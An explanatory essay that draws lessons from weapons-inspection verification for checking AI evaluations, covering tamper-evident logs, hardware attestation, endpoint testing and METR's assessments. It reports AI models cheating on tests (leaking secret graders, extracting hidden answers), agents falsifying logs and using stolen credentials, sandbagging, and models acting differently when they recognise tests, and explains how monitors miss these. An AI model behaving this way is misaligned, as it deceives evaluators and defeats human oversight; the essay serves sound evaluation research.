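In spring 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city in the Urals. American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military biological laboratory in the city. Soviet officials said the victims had caught the disease from infected animals, mostly by eating tainted meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States and showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official account plausible.

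The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. They published their findings with an American colleague in 1993. All 42 bodies had bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, a sign that the victims had inhaled the spores. Thirty-nine also had intestinal damage, which the pathologists attributed to bacteria spreading through the blood. Genuine photographs of the intestines could therefore still suggest the wrong cause.

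Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They worked from an official list of the dead, interviews with families and the dates on gravestones, and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, just before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to affect mainly people downwind of a military laboratory.

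This evidence was convincing because the tissue, the addresses, the dead animals and the weather records came from different people, and officials would have had to falsify all of it consistently. The team could only estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, and the map could not show why the laboratory was making them. The evidence also came 14 years late and depended on two pathologists who took a serious personal risk, so inspectors try to protect evidence from the start.

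### Seals, cameras and samples

IAEA inspectors seal containers, cabinets and their own instruments. A seal should show if somebody has got in, though it doesn't keep anybody out. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) explains that inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, since somebody could leave the seal intact and cut through the back of the box. For some containers, inspectors map the surface, including the welds, with a laser and compare the map with an earlier one.

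The agency's standard seal is a metal cap fixed over the ends of a wire. The inside of each cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which are much harder to copy than a serial number. An inspector removes the seal and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare these marks with a photograph taken before the seal was used. They checked nearly 20,000 seals this way in 2009. The work is slow, and the result arrives after the inspector has left the site.

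Inspectors can check newer seals on the spot. One type sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records the time whenever someone opens the loop. If someone opens the housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys it needs to identify itself. Independent specialists look for weaknesses in every sealing system the agency authorises.

Inspectors use cameras to monitor places they can't keep sealed, such as a pond where staff regularly move used fuel. The camera system that the IAEA planned to introduce in 2012 keeps its sensitive parts and data in a sealed core, so that an outside technician can replace other parts without being able to change the images. Cryptography doesn't help if the lights go out, so the agency developed a battery-powered backup lamp. It also doesn't help if somebody puts a picture in front of the lens, but a radiation detector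 at the exit would give inspectors a second record that the picture wouldn't affect.

Samples need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held them from collection to analysis. The IAEA ships some of its samples in plastic containers, each moulded with a random swirl, and the laboratory must cut open the container to reach the vial. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the inspected state may keep a portion. The OPCW also sends the laboratories control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling them which is which.

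If two laboratories each wrongly report a nerve agent in 1 of every 100 clean samples, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same sample once in 10,000. Using two laboratories doesn't protect against contamination from before the sample was divided. If somebody sprinkled sarin on the soil before the inspector arrived, both laboratories would correctly find sarin.

After the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, inspectors couldn't safely visit the town, so they relied on samples that other people brought them and had no custody record from before they received them. The Syrian government separately handed over samples from the town, and these also contained sarin. This agreement between sources hostile to each other partly made up for the missing record, at least on whether sarin was present.

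### Instruments shared with a plant operator

At a highly automated plant, the operator and the IAEA may both need data from the same expensive instrument. Sharing it saves money and exposes fewer people to radiation, but the operator then has a hand in the evidence about himself. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, describe how the agency deals with this:

- Specialists look for ways to cheat the instrument as this particular plant will use it, in addition to the general review that all IAEA equipment goes through.
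- The instrument, its sensors and its cables stay inside sealed enclosures, and the operator can't get at them unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every software update.
- The data get cryptographic protection before the operator has any chance to change them. This protection should show which sensor they came from, that it collected them at the right time, and that nobody has modified them since.
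- The operator makes his declaration before he sees the reading.

The last rule exists because of measurement error. Suppose a tank holds 500 kg of plutonium but the instrument reads 496 kg. An operator who sees that reading before declaring a quantity can declare 496 kg and take 4 kg, half of what the IAEA thinks a bomb requires, and the declaration will match the reading.

AI evaluators could borrow this rule by having the developer commit to its own test results before it sees theirs. Otherwise, the developer could choose whichever of its runs agrees with the outside score.

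The IAEA plans for an adversary with the resources of a state. This adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, probably has a copy to practise on, and can manufacture counterfeit enclosures. The adversary may also place a radiation source or shielding near the detector, so that it accurately measures a scene that has been faked. Sealing the detector doesn't prevent this, so inspectors also have to consider its surroundings.

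Operators often find these rules insulting and ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would often let operators alter the equipment or the data, and the agency's conclusion would then not be independent. Tolk and Merkle, in *The impact of safeguards authentication measures on the facility operator*, warn that the access inspectors need can also disrupt a plant's work. If a sealed instrument breaks on a Sunday, the operator may have to wait for an inspector.

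The IAEA may still use data from an operator's own, unprotected equipment, but generally as additional information to check against the rest. Most records that AI developers give evaluators would fall into this category.

### Hashes, logs and timestamps

A hash is the digital equivalent of a seal. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter changes the hash completely. With a good modern method, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

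To protect a series of records, the developer can include each hash in the calculation of the next:

Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁ + record n)

This makes the log "append-only", meaning people can add records at the end but can't change or remove earlier ones without leaving a trace.

Suppose a developer runs 200 tests on 1 March. That evening it signs the final hash with its private key and sends it to an outside timestamp service, which adds the date and its own signature. In May the developer hands over the 200 transcripts, and the evaluator recalculates the chain. If somebody has changed one word in run 57, every hash from 57 to 200 will differ. The developer could recalculate the whole chain to fit the edited transcript, but the final hash would no longer match the one the timestamp service signed in March.

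The developer can do this on 1 March without revealing the transcripts, because nobody can reconstruct a transcript from its hash. A branching version of the chain, called a Merkle tree, also lets an evaluator check one transcript without receiving the rest. For a log of a million records, she would need only about 20 hashes, because the number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

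These checks show only that a record hasn't changed since the developer sealed it. They would still succeed if the developer edited run 57 on the afternoon of 1 March and sealed it that evening, or ran 250 tests and sealed only the best 200. The evaluator can reduce the first risk by asking for each record to be sealed as soon as the run ends, on a machine that the testers don't control. The developer can reduce the second by logging each run before it starts, so that a missing result leaves a visible gap. Runs that the developer never logged would show up only in something like the computing accounts.

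Logs can also contain false entries from the moment they are made. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts, about 7% of those Wijk and colleagues examined, and a hash taken at the end of each run would have preserved those false entries. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign of redaction.

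### AI models as analysts of evidence

The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model also used by about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the last visit included 122 from Sol.

Wijk and colleagues openly describe the problems this caused. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

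Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. One of its reasons was that the other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

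The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more likely to collude.

Sol would not have qualified under the IAEA's rules for shared equipment. OpenAI built the model, supplied the access to it, and set the limit on how fast the investigators could use it, which it raised tenfold between the first visit and the last. OpenAI's safety filters interfered with the work until the company provided access without them. OpenAI was helpful, but that does not settle whether the model could be trusted, because a plant operator who maintained the inspectors' detector would usually be helpful too. The investigators had no practical way to establish that the model was free of faults that favoured OpenAI or the agents.

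They were still right to use Sol. Without AI help they could have read only a small part of the evidence, and Sol could direct them to passages that they then read themselves. Once a human has found a quotation in the original transcript, it doesn't depend on Sol's honesty, but a claim that something never happened in any of the transcripts depends on it heavily, because nobody else has read them all.

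Nuclear inspectors calibrate a detector with a source of known strength, and an evaluator can test a model in a similar way. She might plant 60 falsified entries in copies of real transcripts and ask the model to find them. If it finds 45, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 85%. A detector that measures one plutonium source correctly will probably measure the next one correctly too, but a model may catch every kind of falsification the evaluator planted and miss a kind she didn't think of. It might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

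A second model from another developer would help, since it is less likely to miss the same things as Sol or to favor Sol's agents. OpenAI would understandably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but the evaluator could instead run a freely downloadable model on a computer inside OpenAI's offices. That model might read the transcripts less well than Sol, but she could control which version ran and who could change it, as the IAEA does with its instruments.

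### Hardware attestation and the AVERI–Google pilot

An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's computers usually can't tell what those computers are running. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a chip sign a cryptographic statement about which code it is running. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot that used attestation to solve a related problem. An evaluator who sends questions to a developer's model reveals them to the developer, and they could end up in the next model's training data. But the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

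The evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions from a collection called AILuminate that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the method, which relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read:

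1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that outsiders can recognise its signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the computer hashes each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs a report listing the hashes.
3. Each party compares these hashes with the ones it expects. The report also includes a random number that the party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
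4. The developer and the evaluator review each other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that the enclave can confirm that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. If both approve, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties have agreed on, and shuts down.

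In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed the model's answers. In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state without qualification that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the British AI institute used only an old public model and a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the pilot and the earlier trial.

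The technical report is more cautious than the announcement. Gemini depends on proprietary Google code that the team found too difficult to replace for this project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation and had to trust that the uninspected code wouldn't leak the evaluation questions or change the answers.

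AVERI also couldn't fully check what the hashes stood for. Ideally, an outsider would rebuild the enclave's software from its public source code and get the same hash. The source code for Google's enclave operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly. The parties also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.

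The general argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to cheat the customer. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. The equivalent in an IAEA inspection would be a plant operator that owned the building, supplied some sealed parts that the inspector couldn't open, and ran the office that checked the seals. This arrangement is still better than an ordinary test, in which Google would receive the questions. It gives good protection against accidental leaks, but much weaker protection against a developer that is determined to cheat.

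Enclaves can also have flaws. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. The pilot used Intel's enclave technology. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud company has.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot demonstrates a method but gives no evidence of how dangerous Gemini is. Even a flawless attestation would identify only the software and weights in the enclave, and the evaluator would still have to find out whether Google's customers use the same model. The pilot ran on a single graphics chip, so the method also has to be scaled up for the largest models, which need many. Computing overhead was a minor problem, at less than 5%, while legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

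Some of the weaknesses would be fairly easy to fix. Google could run the next test on another company's cloud, and AVERI could verify the chip manufacturer's signature itself, as planned in the full design. Opening up or replacing the proprietary code would be harder, and until Google does so, the evaluator will have to trust the part of the system that runs the model.

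## Checking that the right system was tested to its full ability

An evaluator with a complete set of genuine transcripts can still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. The developer may have tested a checkpoint it never sold, or left on safeguards an attacker would remove. The testers may have used poor prompts or too little computing power, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

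The closest practice in weapons inspection is design verification. A state gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant, and since 1992 the agency has asked for it as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors walk through the site with the drawings, preferably during construction, while they can still see where the pipes go. An undeclared pipe could carry plutonium past the measuring instruments, which would miss it even if they were accurate. Inspectors return throughout the plant's life because the operator may alter it. An AI evaluator also has to compare a system with its description, but a developer can swap one model for another in seconds. The evaluator also can't work out a model's abilities from its weights the way an engineer can work out a plant's capacity from its drawings.

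### Identifying the model

An evaluator who can hash the checkpoint file when she tests it and again at release can tell whether the two files are identical. But if she only sends prompts to the developer's computers, she can't tell whether the file with that hash is producing the answers. Hardware attestation is meant to verify this. Matching hashes is also a stricter test than she needs, because companies often store a model's numbers at lower precision to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash completely even if the model's abilities barely change.

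Confusion about versions can arise without bad faith. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second was the final version, but said the next day that a bug might have affected the results from that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

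An evaluator who can't see the file can compare how two endpoints (the addresses to which users send their prompts) behave. Gao and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024):

1. The evaluator sends the same prompts to both endpoints many times.
2. She measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token.
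3. She adds the average similarity within each endpoint's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two endpoints.
4. She shuffles the answers between the endpoints at random, perhaps 1,000 times, and repeats the calculation. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the endpoints are probably serving different models.

Suppose two answers from the same endpoint match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different endpoints match at 17. The difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both endpoints served the same model in the same way, the difference would be close to zero.

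This test needs no access to the model's weights, but a dishonest company can defeat it in several ways. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it on smaller models that had been replaced with lower-precision copies, and it detected the change less than 20% of the time. They also point out that a company could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Asking a model to identify itself didn't help because a hidden instruction could make it give another model's name. The probabilities a model assigns to each word provide stronger evidence, but many companies don't release them.

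Honest endpoints can also differ because their operators choose different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each of the endpoint's answers. An unusual setting tends to shift all these measurements together, so she adjusts for the common shift and counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

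The company ran this test on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each. It then simulated endpoints that secretly answered a tenth of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it almost never did so when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. That substitution would be especially easy for a developer under evaluation.

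Evaluators of closed models don't have their own copy of the model, so they would have to compare the endpoint they tested with the one customers use. But *DiFR* (2025) notes that tests of this kind show only that the answers are statistically consistent with a model. An evaluator with a trusted copy and the random numbers used to choose each word could check the output much more closely.

A developer that wanted to mislead an evaluator would probably replace every answer with another model's, which is easier to detect than replacing one in ten. But the developer could use a nearly identical model that it had trained to do worse at virology, and the evaluator might notice only if she compared answers about virology. She should therefore include prompts on the subjects she cares about, and send the prompts to the public endpoint from an account that the developer can't link to her.

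### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's choices between pairs of answers.

The version that people could download was a different model from the experimental version on LMArena. The Decoder (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons after users raised concerns. The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

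Meta hadn't broken an explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena allowed customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental", although readers weren't told that the score didn't apply to the downloadable model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that tuning a version to top the leaderboard had been fairly easy, and that the released version had no such tuning.

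An inspector who checked only whether the records were genuine would have found nothing wrong, because real people had voted for real answers. Outsiders discovered the difference because anyone could download the released model and try it. This would have been much harder if the model had run only on the company's computers.

### Settings that can hide an ability

Even with the right checkpoint, the evaluator has to know how the developer configured the system around it.

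| Setting | How it can lower the score | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | A separate program blocks a dangerous answer | A version without filters, or a record of what they blocked |
| Refusals | The model declines a task it could do | A version that doesn't refuse, and separate counts of refusals and failures |
| Tools | The model lacks software or internet access that real users would give it | A list of the tools available to customers and to the developer's staff |
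| Computing budget | The run stops before the model finishes | Results at several budgets |
| Visible reasoning | The evaluator can't tell whether the model tried | The raw reasoning instead of a summary |

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models and information that it intends to make public. It may also provide a "helpful-only" model, which has been further trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI has had outside biologists work through their own scenarios with such a model and judge how much it would help an expert or a novice.

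The right settings depend on what the evaluation is meant to find out. A test with filters on can show how well the product resists misuse, but it can't establish what someone could do with a stolen copy. An evaluator should therefore test with filters on and with them off, and report the results separately, because an average wouldn't describe either situation.

The computing budget includes the number of attempts, because an attacker can keep trying long after a short test has recorded a failure.

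### What a low score can prove

To conclude that a low score means low ability, an evaluator has to rule out other explanations. METR did much of this work when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its report shows how much a result can depend on the setup.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It gave Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest improvement beyond 5 million. This suggests that a somewhat larger budget wouldn't have helped much, though a different method might have. METR also tried running the model with OpenAI's own Codex software, which seemed to perform worse than METR's software.

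When METR read the records of failed runs from an earlier checkpoint, it found that some had failed because the task was ambiguous or required tools the model didn't have. Other runs had succeeded only because the model cheated. METR had another model search 385 runs for cheating, then checked the 27 flagged runs by hand and confirmed cheating in 14.

| How METR counted the runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
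| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Same, without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, without the faulty tasks | About 5 h 15 min |

These differences didn't threaten the conclusion. METR thought models would need a time horizon well above 20 hours to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying, and it expected OpenAI's models to stay below 20 hours for the next six months. With that much margin, METR could tolerate a result that was wrong by a factor of two, but an error that size could change the conclusion when a result is just below a threshold.

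METR also checked that its test could register a much higher score. It combined the best result any model had achieved on each task, which gave a time horizon of about 10 hours. Without such a check, an evaluator might mistake the test's upper limit for the model's.

All this takes time that evaluators often don't get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model in 2026. SecureBio received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and narrowed its assessment. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. A low score after four days is less informative about the model than the same score after 20, so a report should state how long the evaluators had.

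### GPT-5 and OpenAI's written assurances

Evaluators can't learn some of the facts they need by testing the finished model, such as whether the developer trained it to hide its reasoning. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions to answer in writing.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and concluded that the model and modestly improved versions of it were unlikely to automate AI research or survive independently of human control. Another model read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this review and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation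 than before.

OpenAI's written assurances for GPT-5 covered four subjects:

- the abilities OpenAI expected the model to have;
- the pressures it had been under in training;
- the methods available for bringing out its abilities;
- the tools and permissions it had.

The public report doesn't give the exact wording. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the organization had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected its conclusions.

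Three months later, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which shows how much such an evaluation can depend on what the developer says. OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to conceal misaligned reasoning. It said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. It also said it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical tasks without some human oversight. METR had not verified any of these statements and assumed they were true.

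METR was right to ask for assurances from OpenAI and to publish what it had assumed. If OpenAI had secretly known of a technique that tripled the model's performance, METR's careful work on budgets and faulty tasks would not have revealed it. With better access, an assessor could check some of the assurances. For example, she could read the training code to look for rewards that encouraged the model to hide its reasoning. But she would still find it hard to establish that nobody at OpenAI knew of contradictory evidence.

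### The review of gpt-oss

METR was one of the outside organisations that reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. In October 2025 METR published an account of what it had received:

- an early draft of OpenAI's paper on malicious fine-tuning, the further training that a hostile user might carry out;
- a detailed description of the training data and tasks;
- transcripts of tests on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, after the same kind of training.

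METR also met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The material gave METR a good view of the method but not of gpt-oss itself, because the preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the advice, and METR used the published paper to judge how OpenAI had responded.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 and considered six of them highly urgent. These included counting refusals separately from real failures, before and after the training, and showing how scores changed as the model got more computing time. METR also wanted more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten experts.

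OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, although METR's breakdown adds up to eight. METR counted five of the six urgent ones as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed.

The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was also the most important. METR had asked how OpenAI decided whether a model had reached its "High" level of danger. OpenAI first described a holistic judgement, then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It didn't show METR the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to raise the model's score, but it couldn't check what score would have counted as dangerous. If a company keeps its threshold private, it can change the threshold after seeing the result without outsiders knowing.

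OpenAI could have solved much of this by giving METR the thresholds, or just a hash of them, before the tests began. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove a comparison of the draft and final papers, because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. METR removed it and says its conclusions didn't change.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that later helped read the Hugging Face transcripts. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the raw reasoning, and updated answers to some of METR's written questions. That made this one of the better-equipped outside evaluations. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup, and METR couldn't get a reliable measurement.

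In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
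| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The same runs can give very different success rates depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves out the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these rates clearly reflects its true ability, because nobody knows whether it could have honestly solved the five tasks it cheated on.

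An evaluator who received only a list of passes and failures would have seen the highest figure. She needs the transcripts to find the cheating, and readers need all three results to see how much the figure depends on how she treats it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

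METR didn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol probably couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied more heavily on the developer's evidence because the independent measurement had failed. METR also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions.

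### Sandbagging and models that recognise tests

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable. Sandbagging can occur because a developer deliberately trained the model to do badly on dangerous tasks during tests. It can also occur when an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only suppresses it, so that a different prompt brings it back. Or the model may infer that a high score would lead to retraining or restrictions, and give wrong answers to avoid them.

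To sandbag strategically, a model must recognise that it is being tested and control its score. Models have some ability to do both. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a general knowledge test, then told the models to aim for particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were better at hitting these targets. The experiment shows that models can underperform on request, but not that they choose to do so on their own.

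OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any very long-term goal. Both can be right, because a model may change its behaviour in a test without having any plan beyond that test.

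METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by using a monitoring model to search the reasoning in 51 transcripts. The monitor flagged seven, all of which were false alarms. It had previously caught 79% of artificial examples. If 5% of such transcripts contained sandbagging and the monitor performed equally well on them, it would have about a 13% chance of catching none in a sample of 51. METR described its evidence as weak and relied more on the model's score fitting the trend and its other results.

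### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute tested detection methods on models that were known to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between a red team and a team of investigators. The red team trained five versions of an open model. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

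A blue team had 160 working hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal calculations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones.

The transcripts were little help because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. Probes (simple programs trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity) worked better and correctly pointed to deception in one model. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team didn't know which results to trust.

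In the next phase the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It trained them on correct answers to questions from the test and measured whether their scores rose. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But some honest models also improved, so the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly.

An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can train it, test it again and use the higher score without knowing why it went up. But a verifier who wants to know whether the model or its developer tried to deceive her needs to distinguish between the two causes, and this method didn't do that reliably. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that deception in one test may be a sign of deception elsewhere.

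The training result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to real cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. The tests had clear correct answers, but a perfect example of a month-long research project would be hard to write. Training on different tasks also failed against models that sandbagged selectively. The practice game and the main one together had ten models and one blue team, too few to calculate a meaningful detection rate.

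### Newer ways to look for sandbagging

Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect patients who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should score about as well as chance, so someone who scores far below chance probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, guessing should produce about 25 correct answers, and a score of 12 or lower would happen only about once in 1,000 tests.

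*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one model chose option E or F in about 58% of its responses. An evaluator can look for this pattern without seeing inside the model. But a red team like the AI Security Institute's could probably remove the pattern by copying a weaker model's pattern of answers as well as its accuracy.

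A model's reasoning can also suggest underperformance that didn't happen. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some models stated an intention to underperform on programming tasks and then wrote correct code. An evaluator who finds such a statement should still check whether the score fell.

She could do this by changing only what the model believes about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model first answers questions with no label. The questions it answered correctly are then repeated with a note saying they are part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The researchers also train the model on invented documents that reinforce this claim. Anyone who copies this design should also repeat those questions without the label, because a model that got some of them right by luck will do worse the second time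 even if it ignores the label.

Other researchers are looking inside the model for the mechanism behind sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) says that auditors could use its account to bring out hidden abilities, but that a hostile developer could use it to train sandbagging that resists auditors. An evaluator may therefore want to keep some of her methods secret from the developer, which is hard if she runs them on the developer's computers.

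### The case for access to model internals

The methods that worked best in the auditing game require more access than most outside evaluators get. In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI argued for giving evaluators more access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*. The same concern about models recognising tests had already led Apollo to decline to assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both changes required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access doesn't allow. The experiment shows that a model's belief about being tested can change the result. It doesn't show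 that o3 hid dangerous skills, because it measured misbehaviour rather than ability.

Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to find out whether it believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume that models always recognise tests and that this always affects the results. This is a sensible precaution, but the figures don't show that it happens in every test, and internal signals can give false alarms, as they did in the auditing game.

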